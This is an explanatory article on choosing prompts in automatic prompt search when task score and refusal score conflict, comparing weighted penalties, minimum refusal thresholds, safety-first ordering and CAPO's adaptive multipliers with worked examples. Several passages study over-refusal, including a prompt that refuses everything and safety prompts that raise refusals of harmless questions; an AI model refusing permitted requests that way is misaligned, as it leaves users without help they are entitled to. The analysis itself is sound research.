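# Weighted safety penalties and hard refusal thresholds in prompt search

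## How a prompt search chooses between task score and refusal score

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers the same request differently depending on the text that comes before it. Developers use that text, called the prompt, to describe the task. Writing a good prompt by hand is slow because small changes in wording can change the results considerably. In automatic prompt search, a program writes many versions of the prompt, tests each one on examples and keeps the best.

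Most prompt searches have ranked prompts by a single number, usually accuracy on the task. Sinha, Cui and colleagues (2024) warn in *Survival of the Safest* that tuning a prompt for one objective can introduce safety problems once the prompt is in use. A prompt that makes the model better at its task may also make it more likely to help with a harmful request. A search that measures both task performance and safety gives each prompt two scores, and often no prompt is best on both, so the search needs a rule for choosing. It can subtract a penalty for safety failures from the task score, reject every prompt under which the model refuses too few harmful requests, or rank by safety and use the task score only to break ties. These rules can select quite different prompts from the same measurements.

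### The search loop

Nearly all prompt searches have the same basic structure. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a space of possible prompts and a repeated cycle of evaluation, pruning and expansion. Each version of the instructions that the search tests is called a candidate prompt, and the candidates it holds at a given moment are its pool.

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple example of prompt search. The search starts from one base prompt, runs the model on a set of training examples and collects the wrong answers. It then gives the prompt and its failures to a language model and asks for revised versions. It uses a second set of examples, the validation set, to choose which revision to keep. After at most three rounds, the chosen prompt is then tested on a third set that played no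 part in the search, because a prompt chosen for its score on certain examples tends to look better on them than it really is.

Other systems, such as the prompt optimizer GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), keep a larger pool of prompts. GEPA picks a parent prompt from the pool, runs it on a small batch of examples, and has a language model read the record of that run and propose a rewrite. If the rewrite scores higher than its parent on the same batch, GEPA tests it on the full validation set and adds it to the pool. GEPA repeats this cycle until the budget of model calls runs out.

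In all of these search methods, the evaluation step produces a task score, which here runs from 0 to 1. To account for safety, the search adds a second evaluation to the same step.

### How to measure refusals

The refusal score is the share of harmful test requests that the model refuses under a given prompt. Measuring it requires running the model with that prompt on each request and labelling each answer as a refusal or not.

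The requests usually come from a public benchmark. To build *SALAD-Bench*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) gathered harmful questions from earlier test sets and generated more with a copy of GPT-3.5-turbo. They had retrained this copy on about 500 harmful question-and-answer pairs because the ordinary model's safety training makes it a poor source of such questions. They then removed duplicates and harmless items and sorted the rest into 66 categories under six domains, such as misinformation and malicious use. Sinha and colleagues used 150 of these questions in their own tests, 25 from each domain.

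The simplest way to label the answers is to look for stock phrases. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, counts a refusal when the first 20 characters of the output contain an expression such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". This works only if the list covers the phrases the tested models use to decline, which someone has to check by hand. The usual alternative is to have a second language model judge the answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) instructs the judge to answer yes or no to whether the answer explicitly declines the harmful request.

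MD-Judge, the labelling model that comes with SALAD-Bench, classifies replies as safe or unsafe, which is slightly different from detecting refusals. A reply can be safe without refusing anything, so *UniSAFE* reports the two separately. Sinha and colleagues used MD-Judge, so their safety figures are refusal scores only in a loose sense that includes safe replies that don't refuse. Their instructions to the model that rewrites prompts are similarly loose. They count a reply as a mistake only if it helps with a malicious task, and both a canned apology and a request for more information count as not helping.

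Automated labels also contain errors. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) used an automated judge to sort model answers into six types of behaviour. One person checked 105 of the labels and agreed with 72, about 69%. Most of the disagreements were over answers that offered some safe form of help, which are the hardest to classify as refusing or answering.

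### The three rules

Write T for a prompt's task score and S for its refusal score. The safety failure rate is then 1 − S.

The weighted penalty folds both numbers into one. The search fixes a weight w in advance and ranks prompts by

T − w × (1 − S).

A weight of 1 counts a point of refusal the same as a point of task performance. Sinha and colleagues use a weighted sum, w₁T + w₂S, with weights that add to 1. This gives the same ranking as a penalty with w = w₂/w₁, so their default of equal weights is equivalent to a penalty with weight 1. Some searches, such as the one in *CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026), adjust the weight as they run.

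With a minimum refusal rate, the search keeps the refusal score S and the task score T separate. It sets a threshold m, discards every prompt with S below m, and picks the remaining prompt with the highest T. A prompt that meets every threshold is feasible. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits*, call the selected prompt the "best feasible prompt". They knew of no earlier work on prompt optimization that had considered hard constraints.

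Safety-first ordering, or lexicographic ranking, ranks prompt p above prompt q if p has the higher refusal score, S(p) > S(q). It compares their task scores, T(p) and T(q), only if the refusal scores are equal.

Of the three methods, only the weighted penalty lets a large enough gain in task score make up for any loss of safety. A minimum refusal rate rules out every prompt below the threshold, whatever its task score, and gives no extra credit for refusals above it. Under safety-first ordering, one extra refusal outweighs any difference in task score.

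### Six prompts from one experiment

The table gives six prompts from Orthography Analysis, one of the tasks on which Sinha and colleagues tested their search. A to E are their top five under a fixed, equal weighting of task and safety, and F is the prompt they report with all the weight on performance. (Their text labels the weight as applying to the opposite objective, but the figures make sense only on this reading.) The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

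| Prompt | Task score | Refusal score | Refused, of 150 | Penalty score at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.610 | 0.933 | 140 | 0.543 |
| B | 0.640 | 0.900 | 135 | 0.540 |
| C | 0.680 | 0.827 | 124 | 0.507 |
| D | 0.690 | 0.800 | 120 | 0.490 |
| E | 0.690 | 0.793 | 119 | 0.483 |
| F | 0.710 | 0.440 | 66 | 0.150 |

The penalty rule with equal weights and safety-first ordering both pick A, but their agreement is somewhat coincidental. Safety-first ordering picks A because 140 refusals are more than 135, and would still pick it if A's task score were 0.1. The penalty rule picks A by a margin of 0.003, and halving the weight changes its choice to C.

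With a minimum refusal rate of 0.90, only prompts A and B qualify, and the search chooses B for its higher task score. If the minimum is lowered to 0.80, C and D also qualify, and the search chooses D, which has the highest task score of the four. F has the highest task score overall, but it qualifies only if the minimum is 0.44 or less.

Both of these picks sit exactly on their thresholds, since 135 of 150 is 0.90 and 120 of 150 is 0.80, so it matters whether a prompt must reach the threshold or exceed it. Li and colleagues' definition of feasibility requires a score of at least the threshold, but their algorithm requires a score strictly above it. Under the strict rule, the picks change from B to A and from D to C. Such ties are not rare when thresholds are round and test sets are small.

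If the minimum refusal score is 0.95, no prompt qualifies, because that would take 143 refusals and A, the highest scorer, has 140. The rule as stated doesn't specify what to do in this case, and a working system must. Li and colleagues' definition assumes that at least one prompt qualifies, though their algorithm's ranking would fall back on the prompt with the highest refusal score, which is A. One of the procedures in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) returns no prompt when none qualifies.

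E is never worth choosing, because D has the same task score and a higher refusal rate. D dominates E, meaning that it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Prompts that no other prompt dominates are Pareto optimal, and in this pool those are A, B, C, D and F. No rule should select E, but a minimum refusal rate excludes it only with a tie-break. At a minimum of 0.75, D and E are both feasible and have equal task scores, so the search has to compare their refusal rates to choose between them.

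The scores compared above are inexact. With 150 harmful test items, one item moves the refusal score by 0.0067, which is the difference between D and E. It is also twice the margin by which A beats B under equal weights, so a single changed answer would make B the winner. A new random sample of 150 requests would typically shift B's refusal score up or down by about 0.024, which is one standard error. The scores used during the search are even less precise, because Sinha and colleagues used only 60 harmful items at that stage, each worth 0.0167. For the task score, they set aside 50 test items. If each answer is marked either right or wrong, one item is worth 0.02, which is the gap between D and F.

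### Surviving a round and winning the search

A prompt search can use a rule to decide which prompts survive each round and become parents of new ones, and to pick the final prompt when the search ends. A rule that works well for one of these choices may work badly for the other.

Suppose the six prompts above were the pool halfway through a search that discards any prompt with a refusal rate below 0.90. Only A and B would remain, and every later prompt would descend from them. The search would lose F and the wording that gives it the best task score, even if adding one sentence about harmful requests would have raised its refusal rate enough. If the search instead ignored refusals until the last step and applied the same minimum there, it might use its whole budget on descendants of F and finish with no prompt that qualifies. A check at the end can only accept or reject prompts the search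 has already produced, a problem Jawad and colleagues call a "generation gap."

GEPA, which does not treat safety separately, uses different rules to choose parent prompts and to choose the prompt it returns. To choose a parent, it finds the best-scoring prompts on each validation example, drops the dominated ones, and samples from the rest in proportion to the number of examples on which each is best. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore become a parent if it alone solves a few hard examples. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average. *AdaGEPA* (2026) states explicitly that the pruning leaves the pool unchanged, so a prompt that can't be a parent is still considered for the final choice.

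Sinha and colleagues also use separate rules for survival and final ranking. A prompt survives a round if it is the best on one objective among prompts that score about the same on the other, and the weighted score ranks the finalists. Dong and colleagues use a single score to choose parents, decide which prompts stay in the pool and make the final pick. This is simpler, but a badly set weight distorts all three choices.

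### The prompt that refuses everything

If a seventh prompt made the model decline every request, its refusal score would be 1.000 and its task score would be 0. Safety-first ordering would select this prompt. A minimum refusal rate of 0.95 would also select it, because no other prompt would meet that threshold. A weighted penalty would select it only if the weight exceeded about 9.

This prompt is easy to spot because its task score is zero. It is harder to detect a prompt that does its own task well but makes the model refuse harmless requests of other kinds. The task examples contain no such requests, so neither score reflects these refusals. This may hardly matter for a narrow spelling tool, but it matters a great deal for a general assistant. The search then needs a separate measure of over-refusal, which *OR-Bench* (2024) defines as refusing when a safe and plausible answer is possible.

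The standard test for over-refusal is to ask harmless questions that look dangerous. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 of these, such as how to kill weeds in a garden, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. They tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, with and without a safety prompt. Adding the prompt raised full refusals of the safe questions from 0.8% to 9.6% and partial refusals from 0.8% to 9.2%. Partial refusals, in which the model objects and then answers anyway, should count towards the over-refusal rate, as they do in *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026).

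There is some evidence that prompts in general work this way. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with eight families of system prompt and separated two quantities that a refusal score mixes together. Let H be the share of unsafe requests refused, FA the share of safe requests refused, and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

measures how well refusals separate unsafe from safe requests, and

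c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

measures reluctance to refuse anything. Making the prompts more explicit, and adding a default for doubtful cases, lowered c from 0.506 to 0.363, while d′ went only from 2.36 to 2.41, a change too small to distinguish from chance. For a model sitting at those averages, refusals of unsafe requests would rise from about 75% to 80%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4.6% to 5.8%. The three strongest models in the study answered only 28 to 30 questions each, so the finding is firmer for the ten open models. Still, it suggests that a search rewarded for its refusal score will find it easier to make the model refuse more of everything than to make it discriminate better.

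A prompt search can set a limit on over-refusal or make reducing it the objective. Dong and colleagues point out that task accuracy, safety and over-refusal need different test inputs, and their formulation allows each requirement its own data and limit. Jawad and colleagues work on guardrails, which are filters that block or pass requests before they reach another system. Instead of a task score, their search maximizes the share of harmless requests that get through, while holding the missed-attack rate, the share of malicious inputs let through, below a set limit. A filter that blocked everything would meet that limit but score zero on the objective.

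## Survival of the Safest: a fixed weight on safety

The six prompts above come from Survival of the Safest (SoS), a weighted-sum system that researchers at the software company Intuit released in October 2024. The experiments are small by 2026 standards, and their main model, GPT-3.5-turbo, is old. But Sinha and colleagues published both scores for their top prompts as well as the ranking, so readers can work out which prompt would have ranked first under a different weight.

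### How SoS builds its pool

SoS starts from one simple prompt and uses a language model to reword it many times without changing its meaning. In the experiments, the search began with 50 prompts, and about 15 remained after the first evaluation.

In the feedback step that follows, one model call reads the cases that a prompt got wrong and suggests improvements, and another writes the improved prompt. SoS has separate feedback instructions for the task and for safety. The suggested additions in the safety instructions are a step-by-step description of the task, a request for respectful answers and limits on the format of inputs and outputs.

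SoS works on one objective at a time. It repeats the feedback step for that objective until the best prompt improves by no more than 0.01, then switches to the other objective, starting from the prompts it already has. At the end, a crossover step merges pairs of prompts into new ones. A full run took about 12,000 model calls.

Between steps, SoS keeps only "locally optimal" prompts, those that are best on one objective among prompts with similar scores on the other. The tolerance is 0.00001, far less than a single test item changes either score, so in practice "similar" means identical. SoS therefore compares two prompts only when they match on one score, and a prompt can survive even when another beats it on both. SoS does not use the weights in this selection, but it does use them to check whether a round brought enough improvement.

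Sinha and colleagues compared this schedule with two others on a task called Taxonomy of Animals. One switched between the objectives without waiting for the gains to run out, and the other improved each objective in a separate pool and then crossed the results. The prompts had an average safety score of 0.785 under the SoS schedule, 0.407 with separate pools and 0.046 with constant switching. Their average task scores were much closer, at 0.968, 0.954 and 0.987 in the same order. The 0.968 may be a misprint, because the averages for that schedule rise in a nearly straight line as weight moves from safety to the task, and the line ends at about 0.902. The weight chosen at the end only selects among prompts the search has already found, so it cannot produce a safe prompt if the search found none.

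### What the weights produced

The experiments covered three short instruction-following tasks and three harder reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. For three of these six tasks, Sinha and colleagues also ran four earlier prompt searches that optimize only task performance. APE samples many prompts and keeps the best, PromptBreeder and PhaseEvo use evolutionary search, and InstructZero searches over a numerical stand-in for the prompt. Each cell below gives the task score, then the safety score on the 150 SALAD-Bench questions.

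| Method | Sentiment Analysis | Orthography Analysis | Taxonomy of Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhaseEvo | 0.940 / 0.630 | 0.720 / 0.407 | 0.960 / 0.480 |
| APE | 0.930 / 0.960 | 0.690 / 0.300 | 0.790 / 1.000 |
| PromptBreeder | 0.930 / 1.000 | 0.710 / 0.630 | 1.000 / 0.960 |
| InstructZero | 0.930 / 0.980 | 0.510 / 0.360 | 0.820 / 0.910 |
| SoS, equal weights | 0.930 / 1.000 | 0.610 / 0.933 | 0.990 / 0.993 |
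| SoS, all weight on safety | 0.930 / 1.000 | 0.610 / 0.933 | 0.970 / 1.000 |
| SoS, all weight on task | 0.930 / 1.000 | 0.710 / 0.440 | 0.990 / 0.993 |

The last two rows are labeled to match the scores rather than the paper's text, which swaps the two weights. The text defines α as the weight on security, but the Orthography prompt has a safety score of 0.440 at α = 1.0 and 0.933 at α = 0.0. Taxonomy shows the same reversal on a smaller scale, so α must be the weight on the task. The paper makes a similar mistake in its discussion of the three schedules, where it says the combined score falls when the task gets more weight, although the printed figures rise. The calculations below use only the pairs of scores, so the labels don't affect them.

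Of these three tasks, only Orthography involves a serious conflict between the two objectives. On Sentiment Analysis, all three weightings produce the same pair of scores, and PromptBreeder does just as well without measuring safety. A prompt that asks for a one-word label may leave the model little room to answer a harmful question. On Orthography, PhaseEvo's prompt has a safety score of 0.407, and SoS with all the weight on the task has a similar one. Equal weights more than double the number of safe replies but lower the task score by 0.10.

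That drop is a rough estimate. The paper reports 50 test examples per task, but a score of 0.610 isn't possible with 50 answers marked right or wrong, so the test was probably larger or allowed partial credit. On 100 examples, a score of 0.61 has a standard error of about 0.05.

The comparison with the four earlier searches is also a weaker test of SoS than it looks, because none of them had a safety objective. The table is good evidence that a search that ignores safety can end with an unsafe prompt. It can't show that a weighted sum is better than a minimum refusal rate, because no method in the table set a minimum.

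### The weight as an exchange rate

Under the weighted penalty, T − w × (1 − S), two prompts tie when the difference in their task scores equals w times the difference in their refusal scores. A's task score is 0.030 lower than B's and its refusal score is 0.033 higher, so the two tie at w = 0.030 / 0.033, or 0.909. A wins above that weight and B wins just below it. The same calculation for the other neighbouring pairs gives the full set of ranges:

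| Weight w | Prompt selected | Task score | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.909 | A | 0.610 | 0.933 |
| 0.548 to 0.909 | B | 0.640 | 0.900 |
| 0.370 to 0.548 | C | 0.680 | 0.827 |
| 0.056 to 0.370 | D | 0.690 | 0.800 |
| Below 0.056 | F | 0.710 | 0.440 |

The weight determines how the two scores trade off. At w = 0.5, a gain of more than one point in task score outweighs a two-point drop in refusal. The weight doesn't set the refusal rate, which depends on which prompt wins.

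The result also changes unevenly with the weight. Raising w from 0.06 to 0.36 changes nothing, while lowering it from 0.06 to 0.05 cuts the refusal score from 0.800 to 0.440. In SoS's own form, where the two weights add to 1, A wins when the safety weight is above about 0.476, so the default of 0.5 is only just inside A's range. A developer who tried task weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 would get F, D, A, A and A, and never see B or C. The boundaries are also uncertain. If B had refused one more request, the boundary between A and B would have moved from a w of about 0.9 to above 1.1.

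The refusal rate that a given weight produces depends on which other prompts the search has found. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty rule selects D from SoS's original six prompts, with a penalized score of 0.670 and a refusal rate of 0.800. PromptBreeder's Orthography prompt has the same task score as F, 0.710, but a much higher refusal rate of 0.630. If SoS had also found that prompt, the rule would select it over D, with a penalized score of 0.673. The selected prompt would then be less safe, even though the weight had not changed. A minimum refusal rate of 0.80 would select D in both cases.

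The same thing happens between tasks. With equal weights, the top-ranked prompts on the six tasks have safety scores of 1.000, 0.933, 0.993, 0.960, 0.987 and 0.980. These are all fairly high, but a company that required at least 0.95 on every task would have to reject the Orthography prompt, which scored 0.933, and it couldn't tell this from the weight alone.

### Changing the scale of a score

The meaning of a weight depends on the units of the scores. If a developer records task scores from 0 to 100 and leaves refusal scores between 0 and 1, then "equal weights" means w = 0.01 on the original scale, and F wins. Changing the unit of either score has the same effect as changing the weight, so the developer can undo it by adjusting the weight.

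Mistakes of this kind are easy to make. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) describes a search whose score includes a penalty for the tokens, or units of text, that the model processes. In the main text, the penalty for 1,000 tokens equals one percentage point of accuracy. The appendix also gives a formula from another of the paper's scripts, in which the same penalty is ten points.

Some developers rescale each score so that the worst prompt in the pool gets 0 and the best gets 1. This makes the exchange rate between the objectives depend on the pool. In the six-prompt pool, task scores span 0.100 and refusal scores span 0.493. Equal weights after rescaling are therefore the same as w = 0.100 / 0.493, or about 0.20, and the rule picks D. If the search drops F, a losing prompt, the spans shrink to 0.080 and 0.140, the effective weight rises to 0.57, and the rule picks B instead.

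A nonlinear scale changes the relative value of improvements within a score, as well as the score's effective weight. *Defensive Prompt Patch* (2024) describes a genetic search for a short text to append to every user message as protection against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. The search scores each candidate on refusal and helpfulness with two fixed weights. According to *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025), the scores are log-probabilities of a desired refusal to a malicious request and of a helpful answer to a harmless one. On a logarithmic scale, raising the probability of the refusal from 0.01 to 0.02 earns as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8, whatever the weight. Most people who care about refusals would not value those two improvements equally.

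### A prompt that no weight selects

Suppose we add an invented prompt U to the pool, with a task score of 0.655 and a refusal score of 0.850. (A test with 150 requests can't produce a score of exactly 0.850, but a larger test could.) U is Pareto optimal. A and B refuse more often than U but do worse on the task, while C, D and F do better on the task but refuse less often.

A developer who wants the best task score available with at least 85% refusals should choose U, and a minimum refusal rate of 0.85 selects it. No fixed weight on safety can select U, because the weight would have to be below 0.015 / 0.050, which is 0.30, for U to beat B, and above 0.025 / 0.023, or about 1.09, for U to beat C.

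The reason is easier to see on a graph with refusal score on the horizontal axis and task score on the vertical axis, where each prompt is a point. Prompts with the same penalty score lie on a straight line that slopes downward, and a larger weight makes the line steeper. The best prompt is the last point this line touches as it slides up and to the right. That point is always on the convex hull, the outline that a rubber band would form around all the points. The corners on the upper right of this outline are A, B, C, D and F, and the slopes of the edges between them give the boundary weights in the table.

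U lies inside the band. At a refusal score of 0.850, the edge from B to C is at a task score of about 0.667, and U is 0.012 below it. *ParetoChat* (2026) uses the standard term "supported" for a Pareto-optimal point that some weighted sum can select, and "unsupported" for one like U. If the best available trade-offs form a curve that bulges outward, every point on it is supported. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains that if the curve bends inward throughout, only its two ends are supported, and adjusting the weight only makes the choice jump from one end to the other. Prompts are separate points rather than a smooth curve, so gaps like the one around U can appear anywhere. *CRAFT* (2026) raises the same problem for a prompt search that trades task score against prompt length.

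The results of Sinha and colleagues contain a real example. On a task called Color Reasoning, the fourth-ranked prompt has a task score of 0.911 and a safety score of 0.933. No other prompt in the top five beats it on both, yet no fixed weight ranks it first. It outscores the first-ranked prompt (0.903 and 0.980) only if the safety weight is below 0.17, and the third (0.927 and 0.927) only if the weight is above 2.6. The example depends on a single reply, though, because the fourth prompt has only one more safe reply than the third. Without that reply, it would be no better than the third on safety and worse on the task.

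A developer does not have to use just one prompt. Sending half of the requests to B and half to C would give an average task score of 0.660 and an average refusal score of about 0.864, both better than U's. The edges of the hull are exactly the averages that such mixtures can reach, so a weighted sum misses only prompts that some mixture would beat. Mixtures are less suitable when the aim is safety, because a user who gets a refusal from B could ask again and hope to get C. Most developers also want one prompt that they can test and then leave alone.

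A different formula can select U without a threshold. *Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021) describes the weighted Chebyshev method, which can reach every Pareto-optimal point but sometimes returns points that aren't Pareto optimal. It selects the prompt whose largest weighted shortfall from a target is smallest. Suppose the target is 1 on both scores and refusal shortfalls are multiplied by 2.3. The largest weighted shortfall is then 0.345 for U, 0.360 for B and 0.398 for C, so the method selects U. But it does so only for factors between about 2.0 and 2.4, so this method needs careful tuning too. No weighted product of the task and refusal scores selects U.

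How much this matters for SoS depends on whether a user or the system picks the final prompt. U would survive the local selection step, which ignores the weights. In the equal-weight ranking it would come fourth, between C and D, so a user reading the top five could still pick it. A system that automatically returned only the first-ranked prompt would exclude it.

### Later systems

SoS's contribution was to weigh safety against performance on the developer's intended task. Sinha and colleagues present it as the first method to bring safety into prompt optimization, which is true only in a narrow sense, since *Defensive Prompt Patch* came out five months earlier and used fixed weights on refusal and helpfulness.

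The clearest recent use of a fixed weight is the system by Mukherjee and Tanjim of Adobe. It searches over versions of the whole harness, meaning the code that builds the prompts, calls the model and processes its answers. It ranks each version by accuracy plus 1.0 times safety, minus the token penalty, and replaces the current best only if the new total is strictly higher. The coding agent that writes new versions can also read the separate scores and the records of individual runs, so it can see which objective a change helped.

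The more useful addition is to the safety score, which averages the refusal rate on unsafe requests and the compliance rate on matched harmless ones. A harness that refuses everything scores 0.5, the same as one that refuses nothing, so refusing everything is much less attractive than under a pure refusal score.

The safety score was 0.781, compared with 0.569 for a similar search on accuracy alone. The weight doesn't explain the whole increase, because the system also gave the agent written safety advice for each kind of task, and without that advice the score was 0.716. To test sensitivity, Mukherjee and Tanjim re-ranked 14 finished systems with accuracy weights from 0.4 to 0.7. Their system came first on the synthetic tasks and second on the public benchmarks at every weight. This supports the comparison between systems, but it doesn't show what the search would have built with a different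 weight on safety. The weight comparison in SoS has the same limitation, because it also re-ranks prompts after the search.

Other papers let the weight vary or add a fixed threshold. *Steering Frozen LLMs* (2026) describes a router that chooses a prompt for each request using a weighted sum whose weight can change between requests. *SafeCtrl-RL* (2026) combines quality and safety in a weighted product, but overrides the result when a critical safety measure, such as the one for violent content, fails a fixed threshold.

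If the developer has a definite safety limit in mind, the weight has to be calibrated to it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports the effects of miscalibration in a system that generates several answers and picks the one with the highest helpfulness score minus a weighted harm score. Average harm exceeded the limit when the weight was below the calibrated value, while a weight above it kept harm within the limit but made the answers less helpful than they could have been. Similarly, in the six-prompt pool with a minimum refusal rate of 0.80, any weight between 0.056 and 0.370 gives D, the best prompt that qualifies. A lower weight gives F, which fails, and a higher one gives a prompt with a lower task score and more refusals than the developer asked for. Nobody can know that range until the search has produced the prompts.

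*SAPO* (Boateng, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a "critic" agent to rebalance the weights between rounds of the search, and adds a minimum security score. It reports perfect security scores on six tasks from the same two benchmark families that SoS used, with total task accuracy at least 2.6% above that of single-objective searches. According to the abstract, prompts above the minimum are "favored for selection", which is weaker than rejecting all the others.

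## CAPO: weights that change during the search

With Constraint-Aware Prompt Optimization (CAPO), the developer sets a threshold and the search works out the weight. Researchers at Microsoft and an independent researcher released CAPO in August 2026. (*Cost-Aware Prompt Optimization* (2025) is an unrelated method with the same acronym.) Each requirement has its own weight, called a multiplier, which CAPO updates after every round. It raises the multiplier when the leading prompt violates the threshold and lowers it when that prompt meets the threshold with room to spare. Dong and colleagues argue that a weight fixed in advance is inadequate because the hardest requirement to meet differs between models and tasks and can change during a single search.

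### From a threshold to a score

CAPO looks for the prompt with the highest task score among those that meet every requirement. Each requirement sets an upper limit on the average of a measurement for which lower is better. For refusals, that measurement is the safety failure rate, 1 − S, so a minimum refusal rate of m is the same as a limit of 1 − m. In one experiment, Dong and colleagues limited compliance with harmful requests to 5% and refusals of harmless ones to 12%.

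The residual is the measured cost minus its limit, which for refusals works out as m − S. A positive residual means a violation. CAPO ranks prompts by their Lagrangian score,

J = T − λ × (m − S),

where λ is the multiplier. A prompt that misses the threshold loses points, and one that exceeds it gains them. With several requirements, the score has one such term for each.

CAPO still uses a weighted penalty. J differs from T − λ × (1 − S) only by λ × (1 − m), which is the same for every prompt, so at any moment CAPO ranks the pool exactly as a fixed penalty with weight λ would. The threshold affects the ranking only by changing λ from round to round. Since no value of λ ranks prompt U first, CAPO can't rank it first either.

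### One round

The search starts with a single prompt and a multiplier of 1 for every requirement. Each round, CAPO runs the task model under every prompt in the pool and computes the Lagrangian scores. It then samples up to four parents, with probabilities proportional to e^J.

At this setting, high-scoring prompts are only slightly more likely to be sampled. In the six-prompt pool, with a minimum refusal rate of 0.85 and a multiplier of 1, the first draw selects A, the highest-scoring prompt, 18% of the time. It selects F, the lowest-scoring prompt, 12% of the time, even though the model refuses fewer than half of the harmful requests when using F. F's wording therefore has a good chance of reaching later prompts. CAPO can also restrict the draw to the top-scoring prompts, while a variant called CAPO(EA) keeps every prompt in the pool eligible as a parent.

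For each parent, one language model, the critic, summarizes where the task model failed at the task and where it broke a requirement. Another model receives this critique and a list of weights, which are 1 for the task and the current multiplier for each requirement, and rewrites the prompt. CAPO instructs this model to prioritize requirements with larger multipliers, but it may not treat a weight of 4 as twice as important as a weight of 2. Each parent gets two rewrites, so a round adds up to eight new prompts, which CAPO evaluates on the same requests as the other prompts.

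CAPO then takes the prompt with the highest Lagrangian score and uses its residual to update the multiplier:

new λ = λ + 4 × (m − S).

The 4 is the step size, so a shortfall of 0.05 in the refusal score raises the multiplier by 0.2. CAPO then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 10 to 10.

At the end of the round, CAPO keeps the six highest-scoring prompts and discards the rest. It ranks the prompts with the old multiplier, so it may discard one that would have ranked well under the new multiplier. The search runs for at most six rounds by default.

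The update can average the costs of several top prompts, which Dong and colleagues say makes it less sensitive to one noisy measurement. By default, however, it uses only the top prompt's cost.

The step size also brings back the problem of units. If a developer recorded refusals as percentages, a shortfall of five points would add 20 to the multiplier and raise it to the cap. A surplus of five points in the next round would return it to 0. The same problem can arise when requirements have different natural scales. An agent can easily exceed the number of tool calls it needs by 100%, while a refusal score rarely misses its threshold by more than a fraction of that. With one step size for both, the multiplier for tool use changes much faster.

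Dong and colleagues describe a second version, DCAPO, which trains the rewriter. They first teach a language model to imitate successful rewrites from CAPO runs. They then train it by reinforcement learning, using the Lagrangian score of each rewrite as the reward. The multipliers follow the same update as in CAPO.

### The source of the update

The multiplier update comes from constrained reinforcement learning, where a program is trained to earn as much reward as possible while keeping an average cost below a limit. Dong and colleagues cite a 2019 method by Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, among others. These methods alternate between a primal step, which improves the program under the current multiplier, and a dual step, which adjusts the multiplier. In CAPO, rewriting and selecting prompts replaces the primal step.

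Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) use nearly the same update in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, but they train the language model itself instead of searching for a prompt. In each round, their method retrains the model under the current multiplier, using pairs of answers in which a person has marked one as less safe. People then judge whether each answer in a sample from the new model is safe, and the method uses their judgments to estimate the model's average harm. The new multiplier is the old one plus a step size times that estimate, kept between 0 and a cap.

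The method of Du and colleagues differs from CAPO in two ways that matter. Its step size is smaller when the developer plans more rounds, whereas CAPO's is always 4. It also returns a model chosen at random from all the rounds, because the mathematical guarantee applies to the rounds taken together, not to the last one. In practice, Du and colleagues avoided most updates to the multiplier because human judgements are expensive to collect during training. One version of their method kept the multiplier fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The adaptive version started from the model trained with a multiplier of 2 and replaced the human judges with a model that scores harm.

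### The update on six prompts

Suppose a developer wants a minimum refusal rate of 0.85 and applies CAPO's update to the six Orthography prompts. To isolate the multiplier's effect, assume CAPO doesn't rewrite any prompts. It keeps six by default, so it doesn't discard any either, and the pool never changes.

| Round | Multiplier | Top prompt | Refusal score | Residual | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
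| 1 | 1.000 | A | 0.933 | −0.083 | 0.668 |
| 2 | 0.668 | B | 0.900 | −0.050 | 0.468 |
| 3 | 0.468 | C | 0.827 | +0.023 | 0.560 |
| 4 | 0.560 | B | 0.900 | −0.050 | 0.360 |
| 5 | 0.360 | D | 0.800 | +0.050 | 0.560 |
| 6 | 0.560 | B | 0.900 | −0.050 | 0.360 |

From the fourth round on, the top prompt alternates between B, which meets the threshold, and D, which misses it by 0.05. More rounds would repeat the cycle, so the result depends on when the search stops. CAPO's published algorithm returns the prompt with the highest Lagrangian score, using the multiplier from the last update. After six rounds, that multiplier is 0.360 and the algorithm returns D, which is infeasible. After five rounds, it would have returned B.

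For this pool, any fixed weight between 0.548 and 0.909 selects B, the best feasible prompt. The multiplier is in that range in rounds 2, 4 and 6, but it never stays there. B refuses more often than the threshold requires, so the update lowers the multiplier until B is no longer selected. The search then loses feasibility, although Dong and colleagues describe falling multipliers as a way to gain accuracy in later rounds without losing it.

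A single changed answer could alter the exact cycle by replacing B or D with C, because B beats C by only 0.0009 at a multiplier of 0.560, and D beats C by only 0.0003 at 0.360. The search would still switch between prompts, though. No prompt that a weight can select has a refusal score of exactly 0.85, so whichever one leads leaves a residual that moves the multiplier again.

The update works well if the threshold matches the refusal score of one of these prompts. With a minimum refusal rate of 0.80, the multiplier falls from 1 to 0.468 and then to 0.360, at which point D becomes the top prompt. D's refusal score is 0.80, so its residual is zero and the multiplier stops changing. D is also the best feasible prompt at that threshold. With a minimum of 0.90, the search likewise reaches B in the second round and stays there.

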